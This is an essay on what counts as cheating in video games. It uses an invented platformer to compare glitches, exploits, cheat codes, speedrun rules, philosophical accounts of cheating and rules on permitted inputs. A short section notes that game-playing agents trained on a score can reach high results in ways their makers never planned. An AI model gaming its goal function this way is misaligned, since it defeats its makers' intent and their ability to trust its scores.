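# Defining cheating in games: exploits, permitted inputs and debugging tools

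## The parts of a game and the words for misusing them

A video game is a program that takes commands from a player, changes an imaginary situation in response and shows the player the outcome. Most games keep a score or have an ending to reach. Wherever people compete over scores or finishing times, someone has to decide which results count, and arguments about cheating start with that decision. Players, developers and researchers use "cheating" for very different acts, such as typing a secret code, walking through a badly programmed wall, altering the computer's memory and faking a video. The same arguments now come up about programs that learn to play games, since some of them reach high scores in ways their makers never planned.

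An invented game, Lantern Hill, illustrates the differences. A courier runs from left to right through three levels, jumps over pits, fights or dodges guards, and picks up coins worth 10 points each. The controller has buttons for moving left, moving right, jumping and dropping a bomb. Ringing the bell at the end of level three earns 1,000 points and ends the game.

### From the button to the judge

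Any attempt at Lantern Hill runs through a chain with four links:

1. The player sends an input, such as "right" and "jump" together.
2. The program updates the game's state, which is everything it holds in memory: the positions of the courier and the guards, the lives left, the coins collected.
3. The attempt ends in a result. This may be a score, a finishing time or just the fact of having rung the bell.
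4. A judge accepts the result or rejects it. The judge may be a tournament official, a volunteer watching a video, or the general opinion of other players.

Input and update repeat many times a second. One round of them is a frame, the smallest step in which a game updates. Games machines typically run at 50 or 60 frames a second, according to TASVideos, a site that archives runs made with special software, and almost every console game reads the controller once per frame. At 60 frames a second a frame lasts 16.67 milliseconds, and no player, however quick, can act on a finer scale than that. If $s_t$ stands for the state at frame $t$ and $a_t$ for the input, the program is a function $f$ that produces the next state:

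$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$$

Guards that wander at random fit this formula too. Games draw their "random" numbers from an ordinary calculation, which starts from a clock reading, the player's own inputs or a dedicated component, and the current value of that calculation is part of $s_t$. So the same starting state and the same inputs give the same game, and a file containing nothing but button presses is enough to reproduce a whole run. (Newer consoles are less obliging, because their disc drives do not behave identically every time.)

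A game's result can depend on human measurement as well as on the program. In a speedrun, an attempt to finish a game as fast as possible under rules set by a community of players, the judges often help determine the time they are judging. Under the *Rules* of Speed Demos Archive, a site that has hosted speedruns since the hobby's early years, a game without a reliable timer of its own is timed from the frame before the character first moves to the frame on which the player loses control.

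### Six players

One player of Lantern Hill never fights. She holds "right", jumps over the guards and reaches the bell quickly with few points. She acts only at the input link, pressing ordinary buttons, and the program responds as its designers built it to.

Another player wants to reach a high ledge in level two without first finding the ladder. The program throws the courier away from any explosion, which the designers meant as a hazard. The player drops a bomb and jumps so that it goes off in mid-jump and carries the courier up to the ledge. *Twere Well It Were Done Quickly* (Ricksand, 2021) describes a similar trick in Nintendo's *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time*, where speedrunners make the hero leap from a ledge holding a bomb and let the explosion lengthen the jump. This too happens at the input link, and every line of the program works correctly.

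The player who slips through a wall depends on a fault in the program link. Suppose the wall covers pixels 100 to 109, and at the end of each frame the program checks whether the courier's centre is inside the wall and, if so, pushes him back out. A running courier moves 3 pixels a frame, so he cannot cross the wall without landing inside it. A courier thrown by a blast moves 12 pixels a frame, so his centre can go from pixel 99 to pixel 111 without being inside the wall when the program checks. The trick works only from pixels 98 and 99, so the player must position the courier precisely. Programmers sometimes wrote such loose tests on purpose. TASVideos points out that old machines had slow processors, and perfect checking would often have made the game too slow to play.

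A fourth player presses "left, left, bomb, jump" on the title screen and starts in level three with a courier that nothing can hurt. She uses the same controller as everyone else, but her input triggers a part of the program that the developers wrote to grant this power. Her act therefore involves the input link and, through it, the program link. Other codes are passwords entered in a menu or settings that the player supplies when launching the game.

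The memory editor bypasses the input link. He runs a second program alongside Lantern Hill, finds where the computer's memory stores the number of lives, and changes 3 to 99. The function $f$ then computes the next state from one it never produced. Add-on devices such as the Game Genie alter $f$ itself by patching the game while it runs.

The last player plays each of the three levels dozens of times without modifying the game. He then joins the recordings of his best attempts into one video and submits it as a single run. This is usually called splicing, and it misrepresents the result to the judge.

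Splicing can be very hard to detect. In 2009 Speed Demos Archive published a 3-minute-12-second run of the dungeon game *Diablo* by Maciej Maselewski, after its volunteers had checked the video and raised no concerns, and the run stood for some fifteen years. *Analysis of Groobo's Diablo WR Speedrun*, by Cecil and Brown, describes what a team found when it tried to base its own run on Maselewski's. *Diablo* builds its dungeons from a number fixed by the date and time at which a new game starts, so the team could generate every possible game and compare it with the video. No starting number gave the sequence of levels in the video. The levels came from at least 13 separate playthroughs, and a ring that the character picks up vanishes from the inventory and later returns. One level, with monsters placed as in the video, matched only games begun in 2056 or 2074, which the team took as a sign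 that someone had also altered the game.

The category allowed players to record a run in segments at different times, but the segments had to continue the same game, and these could not have. This account comes from the investigators, who argue for withdrawing the record, but they published the numbers and the search commands, so anyone can repeat the central test.

### Glitches, exploits and the developers' own tools

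A glitch is behaviour of the program that its designers did not intend, whether or not anyone ever finds it. An exploit is a player's use, through play, of a glitch or a working mechanic in a way the designers did not intend. The gap in Lantern Hill's wall test is a glitch, and going through the wall is an exploit. The bomb jump is an exploit that involves no glitch. Running past the guards is harder to classify, because it is an exploit only if the designers meant players to fight them, and players often have no way of knowing.

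Not all writers on speedrunning define these terms this way. Ricksand borrows narrower definitions from a video maker called EZScape, who defines a glitch as an unintended mechanic with an unintended result and an exploit as an intended mechanic with an unintended result. By these definitions, the wall trick is a glitch and the bomb jump is an exploit. Ricksand also counts avoiding combat and skipping side-quests as exploits. The narrower definitions are useful for writing rules for runs without glitches, which is Ricksand's purpose. Outside that setting, they leave no word for the act of using a glitch, which the wider sense of "exploit" covers.

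A cheat code is an input that the developers built in to grant powers or skip parts of the game. A debugging tool is a menu, console, command or save function made for inspecting or changing the game's state during development or testing. The two overlap because many codes began as testing aids. Kazuhisa Hashimoto put one of the best-known codes into the 1986 home version of the shooting game *Gradius* because he found the original too difficult to finish. Players argue about debug menus that developers leave in a finished game.

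A glitch and a debugging tool can both get the courier through the same wall to the same pixel, but they work differently. *Code is Law* (Hemmingsen, 2020), a philosophical study of speedrunning, cites the contrast between a player who gets through a wall by technique and one who does it by typing an instruction at a command prompt. With the glitch, the wall test runs but misses the courier, while with the command, the player switches the test off.

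Some tools come from outside the game. An emulator is a program that imitates a games machine so that its games run on other hardware. Most emulators offer save states, which are complete copies of a running game's memory that let play resume from exactly the same point. A game's own save function usually keeps much less, perhaps only the level reached and the coins collected. Loading a save state replaces $s_t$, as memory editing does, but with a state that the program once reached.

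People who make tool-assisted runs rely on this function. They advance the game one frame at a time, try an input, reload, try another, and keep whichever worked best. According to TASVideos, a single run can involve 50 to 200,000 such corrections. The result is a recorded sequence of controller inputs. Playing it back to an untouched copy of the game uses only the input link, even though composing it may have taken thousands of interventions in the state.

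### When the player is a program

An agent is a program that chooses inputs to a game. The chain stays the same, except that instead of a controller the agent has an interface that its makers assign to it. For Lantern Hill, the interface could be the game's four buttons and a picture of the screen on every frame.

The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an input given what it has observed. For example, part of a policy might be to press "right" and "jump" with probability 0.95 if a pit is less than 20 pixels ahead. In symbols, $\pi(a \mid o)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ gives to input $a$ after observation $o$. People rarely write such rules by hand. An agent trained by trial and error makes thousands of attempts, and after each batch the training procedure makes the inputs that led to high totals more likely. An agent built on a language model can instead be given the aim and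 a description of the screen in words, and reply with a button to press.

A policy's total is measured by the goal function, also called the reward function, which is the number that the agent's makers train it or tell it to maximise. Lantern Hill's own score is an obvious candidate. Because attempts vary, policies are compared by their average score. A policy that ignores coins and rings the bell in 9 attempts out of 10 averages $0.9 \times 1000 = 900$ points. One that first collects 20 coins, and then rings the bell in only 6 attempts out of 10, averages $200 + 0.6 \times 1000 = 800$. Training on the score therefore favours the policy that ignores coins, regardless of which behaviour the makers hoped to see. Another goal function, such as one that subtracts a point for every second that passes, might have ranked the policies differently.

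The goal function also partly serves as the judge. Nobody watches most of the attempts an agent makes in training, so whether an attempt counts as good depends on a number computed from the game. A person may look only at the finished agent, or only at its average score.

### Four things "the rules" can mean

Someone who complains that a Lantern Hill player "broke the rules" could be talking about the code, written competition rules, what other players accept, or what the designers intended.

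Carter, Gibbs and Arnold (2015), in *The Demarcation Problem in Multiplayer Games*, speak of coded rules, with which designers rule out an action by not making it possible. For example, nobody can turn a soldier in the shooting game *Halo* into a dinosaur. Scully-Blaker, in *The Speedrunning museum of accidents*, treats the code as a game's explicit rules and concludes that speedruns never conflict with them. Hemmingsen thinks that code is more like physics than rules, since a law of nature makes things possible or impossible but doesn't forbid anything. That seems right. If the program's code were a rule book, the player who types a cheat code would comply with it as fully as the one who runs past the guards, because the developers put the cheat code in the program. The player who edits memory is different, since his 99 lives did not come from the program.

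Written competition rules come from someone with the authority to enforce them. The *Site Rules* of the leaderboard site Speedrun.com bar cheat codes, save states and outside tools that alter the game's memory, unless the rules for a particular game make an exception. Speed Demos Archive bars codes that help the player but accepts cosmetic ones, and it expects runners to use every glitch that saves time, which would include slipping through the wall.

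Players share norms about acceptable play that go beyond any written rules. Carter and colleagues call these norms informal rules, and philosophers of sport use the word "ethos" for the shared, unwritten understanding of how a game's rules apply. Such norms can be written down. *Ocarina of Time* has a "glitchless" category whose organisers admit, as Ricksand reports, that they cannot say exactly what a glitch is, so they voted and published a list of allowed and banned techniques. Written rules can also rely on unwritten ones. Speedrun.com tells runners that an act missing from its list is not necessarily allowed, and advises them to ask a moderator about anything far outside normal expectations.

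The designers' intentions are the hardest of the four to establish. Few studios publish them, so players infer them from the game and can get them wrong. Scully-Blaker's "implicit rules" are the ones that players generally assume to exist, for example that a hero cannot walk through something solid. Ricksand replies that *Ocarina of Time* contains an entire dungeon of solid-looking walls that the player *has* to walk through. Intentions also don't always match the other three senses. Lantern Hill's designers meant the wall to stop everyone, but Speed Demos Archive would still accept the run that goes through it. The site would reject a run that used the invulnerability code, even though the designers built that code deliberately.

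## What makes an act in a game cheating

Philosophers have discussed what counts as cheating mainly in sport. Their accounts are easiest to compare on a single case, the use of a bomb blast to get through the wall in Lantern Hill. Suppose the wall blocks a short cut in level two, and a player who goes through it rings the bell thirty seconds earlier than she would by going round. She presses only the game's four buttons.

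### Suits on goals, rules and attitude

Most of the debate starts from Bernard Suits, who wrote *The Grasshopper* (1978) partly to refute Ludwig Wittgenstein's claim that no single feature is common to all games. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Sport* (2020) explains that Suits thought he had found four such features.

Every game has a goal that people could reach without playing it, which Suits calls the pre-lusory goal, from the Latin word for play. In golf it is a ball in a hole, and in a marathon it is a runner across a line. Winning is a further goal, the lusory goal, which makes sense only inside the game. The constitutive rules, which make the game what it is, forbid more efficient ways of reaching the pre-lusory goal, such as dropping a golf ball into the hole by hand, and leave only less efficient ones. Players also need the lusory attitude, meaning that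 they accept the rules just because doing so makes the game possible. Suits's short definition of playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

In Suits's view, someone who has resolved to break the rules whenever nobody is looking isn't playing, because she lacks the required attitude, even if the chance never comes and every move she makes is legal. Nor can anyone really win by cheating. In a passage quoted by The Marginalian (2026), a literary website, Suits imagines cheating to get the pot: "then I have changed my end from winning a game to gaining money".

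Suits distinguishes the cheat from two other people who fail to play properly. The cheat cares about the goal but not the rules. The trifler follows the rules but ignores the goal, like someone who spends an hour in Lantern Hill trying to make the guards stand in a row. The spoilsport cares about neither, like someone who unplugs the game. More than forty years later, Burke still considers all three in *'A vision of paradise lost'*, an article on coaching.

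The Dutch historian Johan Huizinga had contrasted the cheat and the spoilsport decades earlier. Consalvo (2009) illustrates his contrast with chess in *There is No Magic Circle*. The cheat moves a piece while her opponent is distracted, and the spoilsport sweeps the pieces onto the floor. Consalvo points out that the cheat may be the person most invested in the rules, because her secret move gains her nothing unless her opponent follows them. Suits's cheat can therefore disregard the rules only for herself.

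By Suits's definitions, whether the player at the wall is cheating depends on which rules apply. If she has entered a contest that puts the wall off limits, she is a cheat, because she wants the result without following the rules. If she is running under the rules of Speed Demos Archive, which allow time-saving glitches, she is a model player with the full lusory attitude. She could get the courier to the bell far more easily by editing the memory, but she refrains so that there can be a race at all. Suits leaves open how to find out which rules a game has.

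### Written rules, shared understandings and the point of a game

Formalists hold that a game consists only of its written rules. Strict formalists also hold the logical incompatibility thesis, that nobody can play a game while breaking its rules.

Fred D'Agostino, drawing on Michael Quinn, argued that if playing simply means following the rules, as formalists hold, then a cheat isn't playing and it makes little sense to penalise her. Honest mistakes raise the same problem, since a tennis match would end with the first ball hit out and a sprint with the first false start. Formalists reply that games also have regulative rules, which set penalties and determine how play resumes after a breach. Graham McFee objects that the rules alone do not settle whether a given rule is regulative. If a footballer handles the ball once to stop an attack, the other side gets a free kick and the match goes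 on, but if all the players handled it all the time, they would no longer be playing football.

To decide whether the wall trick is cheating, a formalist first needs a text that states the rules. The program's code is a poor candidate because, as Hemmingsen argued, it works more like physics than like law. A leaderboard's rules are a much better one, and they settle the question if they list the trick. But a runner may discover a new trick that isn't listed, and the formalist then has nothing else to consult. The player at home may have no written rules at all.

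D'Agostino's own remedy, in *The Ethos of Games* (1981), was to add the players' unwritten conventions, which he called the ethos, to the written rules. No written rule obliges footballers to kick the ball out of play when someone is hurt, yet they blame a player who carries on. Amateurs in a park often ignore the offside rule that professionals enforce to the centimetre. On this account, the player who goes through the wall cheats if and only if the people she plays with treat walls as solid. This matches speedrunning practice, which has separate categories for runs with and without glitches.

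The usual objection to conventionalism is that it gives no grounds for criticising a convention. If the players in a league agree never to pass to a black team-mate, that is their ethos, and a conventionalist has no basis within the theory for calling it a bad one. The wall raises the same problem in a harmless form. If the runners of Lantern Hill vote on Friday to ban the trick, a run that would have set a record on Thursday no longer counts. The conventionalist can report the vote but cannot say whether the ban was a good idea.

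William Morgan tries to repair the theory by separating surface conventions, which only coordinate behaviour, from deep ones, which express why people play the sport at all. The amateur ideal of playing for love of the game is a deep convention, and it gives grounds for criticising the surface convention of fouling on purpose. Critics ask what would justify the deep conventions themselves. *Formalism Conventionalized* makes a more modest use of conventions to defend Suits's definition. It borrows David Lewis's account, in which people coordinate by doing what they expect one another to do, and uses conventions only to pick out and adapt the rules of the game. This would help with the player at the wall, since it explains how she can know which rules she has accepted, but it does not settle how the runners should vote.

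Interpretivists, also called broad internalists, think both rules and conventions rest on principles that give the game its point, above all the skills it exists to test. Their favourite example, introduced to the debate by John Russell, is an 1887 baseball game between Louisville and Brooklyn. Reddy Mack of Louisville had already scored when he got in the way of Brooklyn's catcher so that a team-mate could score too. The rules then forbade interference only by base runners, and Mack had stopped being one when he crossed home plate. The umpire called the team-mate out anyway. Russell argues that if the umpire had followed the text, players would have learned to grapple with fielders after scoring, whereas baseball is a test of running, batting, throwing and catching. The authorities later changed the rule to fit the decision.

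An interpretivist umpire in Lantern Hill would ask why the wall is there. If its purpose is to send the courier past six guards, then going through it skips part of the test, much as Mack's wrestling did. But a speedrunner can reply that her contest tests knowledge of the program and the ability to place a courier on one of two pixels. Mack's umpire had one established sport to interpret, but the wall belongs to both the designers' game and the runners' race, so an interpretivist has to choose between them before the theory yields an answer. Critics of interpretivism make the related complaints that its principles are too vague to guide decisions and that it neglects the history of actual sports.

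### Conditions that cheating might require

Another approach is to list the conditions an act must meet to be cheating, without defining what a game is. Common sense suggests that cheating means intentionally breaking the rules to gain an advantage. Many people would add that the cheat hides what she does and wrongs an opponent. Each of these five conditions faces a counterexample, though some counterexamples are better than others.

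It seems possible to cheat without breaking a rule. In *Solving the Puzzle of Cheating in Video Games*, Horn describes a gambling shop in *Ocarina of Time* where Link must pick the right one of two chests five times in a row. If he guesses, his chance of success is $(1/2)^5 = 1/32$. He can instead use the Lens of Truth, an item found elsewhere in the game, to see what each chest contains. The shop has no rule against this, but it looks like cheating. Horn distinguishes Link, who takes advantage of the shopkeeper, from the player, who cheats nobody. A defender of the condition that cheating requires breaking a rule can reply that Link broke an unwritten one, since a game of chance presupposes that the customer can't see into the chests. The condition therefore holds only if "rule" includes unwritten rules.

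A player can cheat without seeking an advantage over an opponent. A boxer who takes a bribe to lose is cheating, even though he ensures his own defeat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions players who break a rule to make up for a refereeing error that favoured the other side, wanting only to restore the balance. Parker (2006), in *Cheating by Video Game Participants*, notes that a cheat may aim to disrupt play or hurt others rather than to win.

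Parker nevertheless treats deception as essential to cheating, adopting Huizinga's description of the cheat as someone who pretends to be playing the game. A player called Paul is a counterexample. He talked to Consalvo about cheating in a game with other people, and defended it by saying that they were all doing the same and "we all knew it", so nobody was pretending. Oliver Leaman has argued that cheating is morally acceptable where all the competitors recognise it as an option. If he is right, calling an act cheating does not even imply that it was wrong. Paul himself called what he did cheating and felt he had to excuse it, which makes it less convincing to reply that the players had only agreed on a looser game and were using an old word for it.

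Intention is the hardest condition to remove from a definition of cheating. S. K. Wertz, whom Horn quotes, holds that a person can cheat unintentionally by changing the conditions for winning in favour of one side. If a runner's brother secretly patched her copy of Lantern Hill so that the courier moved faster, she would be cheating by Wertz's definition without knowing it. Most people would probably say instead that her brother cheated and that her time doesn't count. Similarly, if a runner in a glitchless race falls through the wall by accident, the officials may cancel the run, but few people would call her a cheat unless she noticed and kept quiet.

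Cheating does not require a wronged opponent either. Suppose only one person has ever entered Lantern Hill's "no jumping" category, and she splices her video. She has no rivals, but she has still deceived the volunteers who check the run and everyone who watches it.

### Fouls that expect the penalty

Warren Fraleigh's 2003 definition, quoted by Ricksand, combines most of these conditions. For him, to cheat is to break the rules on purpose, where "the rules" means a suitable reading of them that the players have in common. The cheat acts to gain an advantage for herself or her team-mates, and tries to avoid detection to escape the penalty. Because Fraleigh refers to an interpretation rather than the rules themselves, his definition can include unwritten norms. It does not require a wronged opponent. The definition excludes the thrown fight and Paul's open cheating, so it is too narrow to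 cover everything people call cheating, but it does identify the kind of act that officials most need to catch.

It also separates cheating from the strategic foul, in which a player breaks a rule knowing that the referee will punish her, because she prefers the penalty to the alternative. For example, a basketball player may grab an opponent who is about to score on a fast break. A well-known case in football is the 2010 World Cup quarter-final, when Uruguay's Luis Suárez blocked a shot on the goal line with his hands in the last seconds of extra time. A goal would have put his team out. The referee sent him off and gave Ghana a penalty kick, which professionals score about three times in four. Ghana missed, and Uruguay went through.

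Philosophy Now's *Galahad vs Odysseus* describes two attitudes toward what Suárez did. The Odyssian admires the cleverness of a man with nothing to lose, while the Galahadian denies that the end justifies the means. Whichever attitude one takes, Suárez did not cheat by Fraleigh's definition, because he committed his foul in front of the referee and several hundred million viewers. Nicholas Dixon makes a similar distinction. According to Human Kinetics' *Competition and Fair Play*, he treats cheating as deceitful rule-breaking and classes strategic fouling, trash talk and psychological trickery as gamesmanship.

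Many penalties in video games are worth taking. Say the courier has fetched a key from the far end of level two and must carry it back to the start. Walking takes forty seconds. Running into a guard takes five and loses him one of his three lives, but it returns him to the start with the key still in his hand. A player in a hurry will run into the guard on purpose. Robert Simon, who defends some strategic fouls, says that a penalty can be a price rather than a punishment, and the lost life works as a price here. Simon would mostly limit such fouls to the end of a close match, when the losing side has no other way to catch up. Ricksand observes that this limit makes little sense in a speedrun, where a runner may know before she starts that she can't beat the record without the trick.

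Ricksand extends Fraleigh's distinction to glitches. Dying on purpose resembles a strategic foul, since the player expects the program to register the death. He argues that slipping through a wall is cheating in some sense, because the program tries to "detect" where the hero is and the player passes through a blind spot. In *The Wind Waker*, another Zelda game, a player can let Link's health reach zero and have him grab a healing item before the program registers his death. Ricksand counts this as evasion too.

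The comparison uses "detect" in two senses. Fraleigh's cheat hides from someone who could penalise her. The wall test in Lantern Hill can only push the courier back; it cannot penalise anyone. Moderators can penalise a speedrunner, but she sends them a video that plainly shows the trick. She is not hiding from anyone, so by Fraleigh's definition she is not a cheat. She would be one if she entered a glitchless category and cut the trick out of the recording.

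### What players told Consalvo

All these arguments appeal to what people would call cheating, and Mia Consalvo, a media scholar, asked players how they defined it. Her book *Cheating* (2007) draws on interviews, her own exploration of an online game, and a study of the magazines, strategy guides and add-on devices that taught players how to approach games. *Gaining Advantage* (2005), an earlier version of the chapter on definitions, is based on in-depth interviews with 24 players and an open-ended survey of 50 more. Consalvo began with some of her own ideas about cheating but let the players define it. The subject was touchy, and in *Rule Sets, Cheating, and Magic Circles* (2005) she recalls that some people reacted as if she had asked them to reveal an utter lack of ethics.

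The players disagreed about what cheating was and when it was acceptable. Conway (2010), in lecture slides on the book, lists the main positions. Some players count anything other than getting through the game on your own as cheating. The Strong National Museum of Play's *The Magic Circle* calls these players purists, and Parker describes the kind of help they object to as unearned knowledge, such as a map someone else has drawn. Other players count only breaking the game's rules or using cheats for unearned benefits. A third group thinks cheating requires another player as its victim, and measures it by the harm done.

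These positions differ on the thirty seconds. For the purist, much depends on where the player learned the trick. She got through on her own if she found the gap in the wall after a week of throwing bombs, but if she read about it on a website, she had cheated before she pressed a button. Someone who cares about rules will ask what the category allows, and someone who cares about victims will ask whether anyone else was racing.

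Seventy-four people are enough to show that players disagree, but not how many players hold each view, and a survey of usage can't settle who is right. In *The Assemblage of Cheating*, De Paoli and Kerr think that players on both sides, and Consalvo in her own conclusions, assume that cheating means gaining an unfair advantage over others. They object that researchers who start from that definition will look only at the advantage and miss the arrangements around it. Their example is trout fishing in the Italian region of Trentino, where anglers may use artificial lures in artificial lakes but not in natural ones. The lures attract trout equally well in both, but the licence, the local regulations and the guards who enforce them make using one cheating in a natural lake. Similarly, crossing the wall saves thirty seconds in every category, but only some categories forbid it.

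Scholars and players disagree about whether a person can cheat alone. Wertz thinks it is possible, because self-cheaters deprive themselves of the skill, pride and pleasure that the rules would have given them. Horn thinks it is impossible, because he defines cheating as having an unfair advantage over someone, and having one over yourself would require two selves at once. He argues that people who say they have cheated themselves have just started playing a different game, and that they have no reason to prefer the old one. Parker calls solo cheating a very minor sin, if it is one at all, and compares it to cheating at solitaire.

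Horn's argument is too hasty. A dieter can break on Tuesday a promise she made to herself on Monday, and this requires only one self and a memory of the promise. A player who has promised herself to finish Lantern Hill without glitches can let herself down in the same way. Sue, one of Consalvo's players, used cheat codes only after completing a game once on her own, so she felt bound by something even with nobody watching. Still, Horn is right that a player who breaks such a promise harms nobody else and is free to change her mind about the rules. She loses that freedom when she tells a friend that she finished without glitches.

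### Glitchless runs and what is true in Hyrule

Organisers of glitchless runs have to list which techniques count as glitches. Nearly everyone agrees that walking through a wall is one, but tricks that use working parts of the game are harder to classify. Ricksand takes his main examples of these from *Ocarina of Time*. When Link dies, he reappears at one of several fixed places, so runners kill him on purpose to avoid a long walk. This is called deathwarping, and runners can get the same effect by saving, quitting and reloading. In the Fire Temple, the player is supposed to jump between platforms above a lake of lava, but in some rooms it is quicker to run across the lava and lose a little health. Another example is the bomb jump. Ricksand looks for a principle that could allow such techniques while excluding glitches and cheat codes, and he argues that none of the sporting theories provides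 one.

If a formalist treats the game's code as its rules, the cheat codes are as legal as the wall trick. A conventionalist can accept any list the runners like, but can't give a reason for what is on it. Ricksand considers this arbitrary and repeats Dixon's objection that a conventionalist must endorse each new custom as readily as the one it replaced.

An interpretivist might have to reject speedrunning altogether, because the best interpretation of most games, taken whole, does not include finishing as fast as possible. If runners answer that theirs is a different game with its own purpose, they are making up the rules by agreement, which is conventionalism. Ricksand therefore tries applying interpretivism to one mechanic at a time, accepting speed as the goal but requiring each action to serve its ordinary purpose. This excludes walking through walls but lets Link run past enemies, since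 running is for getting around. But the ordinary purpose of death and lava is to punish, and a player who uses them for transport deliberately misreads them. This approach therefore excludes the bomb jump, the use of lava and deathwarping as well as the glitches.

He considers two further defences, that these tricks demand skill and that they make runs beautiful to watch. Either standard would also count against accepted play. One item in *Devil May Cry* kills every enemy on the screen at once, which takes no skill and is entirely legal. Requiring beauty would count against some accepted techniques, such as swimming back and forth for minutes in *The Wind Waker* while pausing the game at every turn to build up speed.

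Ricksand's own proposal draws on the philosophy of fiction. Philosophers such as Kendall Walton hold that what is true in a story is what the work prescribes that its audience imagine. It is true in *Ocarina of Time* that magic exists in Hyrule, because players are meant to imagine that it does. Ricksand first considers allowing any mechanic that does not contradict the game's story, but rejects this because the story amounts to an ideal playthrough, in which the hero does everything in order. He settles on a weaker test, which allows a mechanic in a glitchless run if and only if using it does not contradict what is fictionally true about the world where the story takes place.

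The bomb jump is legal because explosions push people in Hyrule, even though Link doesn't blow himself across a chasm in the story. He can also visit the temples in any order, since no law of nature there fixes the sequence. But nothing in the story makes him invincible, so most cheat codes count as cheating. The table shows how each approach classifies the main techniques. The fictional-truth entries for lava and deathwarping extend Ricksand's reasoning to cases he uses against the other theories.

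| Technique | Code taken as the rules | Each mechanic used for its ordinary purpose | Fictional truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running past enemies | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Bomb jump | allowed | banned | allowed |
| Crossing lava at a cost in health | allowed | banned | allowed |
| Deathwarping | allowed | banned | unclear |
| Slipping through a solid wall | allowed | banned | banned |
| Invincibility code | allowed | banned | banned |

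Under this principle, the blast can throw the courier any distance, but people in his world don't pass through stone, so a glitchless run can't save the thirty seconds by going through the wall. The principle improves on the list because it gives a reason for treating the bomb jump and the wall differently that doesn't depend on a vote.

Deathwarping is a problem for Ricksand's principle. Players may be meant to imagine that some power revives Link at the temple door, or the return may only be a convenience of the program, like the pause screen, with no corresponding event in Hyrule. Saving, quitting and reloading are not events in Hyrule. Ricksand concedes that the principle can't be applied to abstract games, which have no fictional world, and that some moves stay debatable, such as extending a jump by swinging a sword in mid-air. He answers the objection that fans could declare any glitch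 to be magic by saying that players should add nothing the work does not license, and that they can judge this by asking what a hypothetical designer would have meant. This makes designers' intentions relevant again, though in a form that players can argue about using only the game itself.

The content of Ricksand's principle does not depend on convention, but it would govern a leaderboard only if runners agreed to adopt it. He accepts that it would disqualify most of the glitchless runs on current lists. The principle sets out for organisers what "glitchless" should mean, but it is not a general test for cheating. In a category where runners have agreed to use glitches, the player who goes through the wall keeps the thirty seconds she saved.

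## Which inputs count as permitted

A permitted input is a command that the game's ordinary controls, or an agent's assigned interface, allow the player to send. The player who goes through the wall in Lantern Hill presses only the game's four buttons, and her defence depends largely on that. People who run competitions also check how fast and precisely the player sent the command, what information she had at the time, and what machine received it. Breaking the limits on any of these, including the command itself, is usually enough to void a run, but staying within them all may not clear a player of cheating.

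In the notation for Lantern Hill, a limit on commands fixes the set of allowed values for each input $a_t$, a limit on the machine fixes the function $f$, and a limit on information fixes how much of the state $s_t$ the player may see. Timing doesn't appear in the formula. The program receives one input per frame and has no record of whether a person or a script produced it, or how long the frame lasted in real time.

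### Commands that no thumb can send

On many console controllers, the direction pad is a single cross that rocks on a pivot, so pressing "left" lifts "right". The console receives a separate signal for each direction, and a programmer who assumes that "up" and "down" never arrive together may not write code to handle that case. Speed Demos Archive names *The Legend of Zelda: A Link to the Past* as a game that behaves oddly when they do. The site bans these "impossible inputs" because a player needs a worn-out controller, a non-standard one or excessive force to produce them, and it treats them as a modification of the hardware. Lantern Hill's controller has separate buttons for left and right, so pressing both at once would require none of these.

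Makers of tool-assisted runs don't have to perform their inputs by hand, but they have argued about the same inputs. In *Debate*, a thread on the TASVideos forum, SmashManiac asked whether a run should be free to use opposite directions, or buttons that no normal controller has. A member called Nach compared the console to a black box and argued that anyone may build a controller for it, so any input through the port is fair. Warp held that playing a game means taking the controller and pressing its buttons, and that anything else is abuse of the hardware.

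The members were thinking of a real run of *Super Mario World*. The Super Nintendo reads sixteen signals from a controller port, and the standard pad uses twelve of them. The run used the four spare signals, together with corrupted memory, to force the game into its ending. Nach pointed out that the console's mouse and light gun also use signals that the pad doesn't. The inputs allowed by "the ordinary controls" therefore depend on which controls are meant.

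One member wondered whether impossibly fast reflexes could get left and right into a single frame. AnS, who writes emulators, settled that question by explaining that a game registers only the buttons held at the instant it reads the controller. But another member remembered a video of someone producing left and right together on an unmodified Super Nintendo controller, and a third found it. If the video is genuine, the ban at Speed Demos Archive excludes an input that an ordinary controller can send, though with difficulty.

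### One finger doing the work of several

A controller with turbo-fire sends repeated presses while the player holds a button down. A game that reads the controller once a frame registers a new press only if the button was up on the previous frame, so at 60 frames a second it can register at most 30 presses a second. Few people can tap even 15 times a second. Speed Demos Archive bans turbo-fire unless the game offers it as an option or the console came with it, as the TurboGrafx-16 did. Whether the same press rate is fair on a given console therefore depends on whether every competitor had the feature.

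For PC games, the site bans scripts and macros, which carry out a series of actions at a single key press, whether players write them in the game's own console or in an outside program such as AutoHotkey. Players may assign any action to any key, however, and the site expects them to do so. In the *Half-Life* games, runners assign "jump" to a free-spinning mouse wheel. One flick sends a burst of jump commands, and with luck one arrives just as the character lands, which lets the character keep its speed. The flick takes hardly more skill than a script would, so the ban can't rest on skill alone. But runners can follow it without arguing over how hard each trick is.

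Valve, which makes the team shooting game *Counter-Strike 2*, changed its rules on permitted inputs in August 2024, after keyboards with built-in automation came on sale. Shots in *Counter-Strike* are less accurate while the shooter is moving. A player running left who wants to fire can stop almost at once by releasing the left key and tapping the right one. This technique, called counter-strafing, is easy to mistime. If she presses right before releasing left, the two commands cancel out and she coasts. She also coasts if she presses right too late. A keyboard with a feature such as Snap Tap solves both problems by reporting the left key as released when she presses right, even if she is still holding it down.

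*Valve is cracking down on Snap Tap keyboards and more binds* (Valerie, 2024) reproduces Valve's notice and release notes on the Steam forum. Valve wrote that coordination and reaction time had always been key to mastering the game, and that it would no longer allow players to bypass them with scripts or hardware. It would kick players from a match if it suspected them of "automating multiple player actions from a single game input", at first only on its official servers.

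Valve also disabled key binds that combine several movement or attack commands. These included null-binds, which do in software what Snap Tap does in the keyboard, and jump-throw binds, which make the character jump and release a grenade with one key. Valve admitted that players had long accepted jump-throw scripts because they allowed throws that were otherwise impossible. By the time of the ban, Valve had changed the game so that a jump followed by a quick throw worked reliably without a script. PC Gamer's *Valve says 'we've decided to draw a clear line'* called the new policy something of an about-turn. According to devtrackers.gg's *Counter-Strike 2 Dev Tracker*, Valve added detection options in September for servers it doesn't run.

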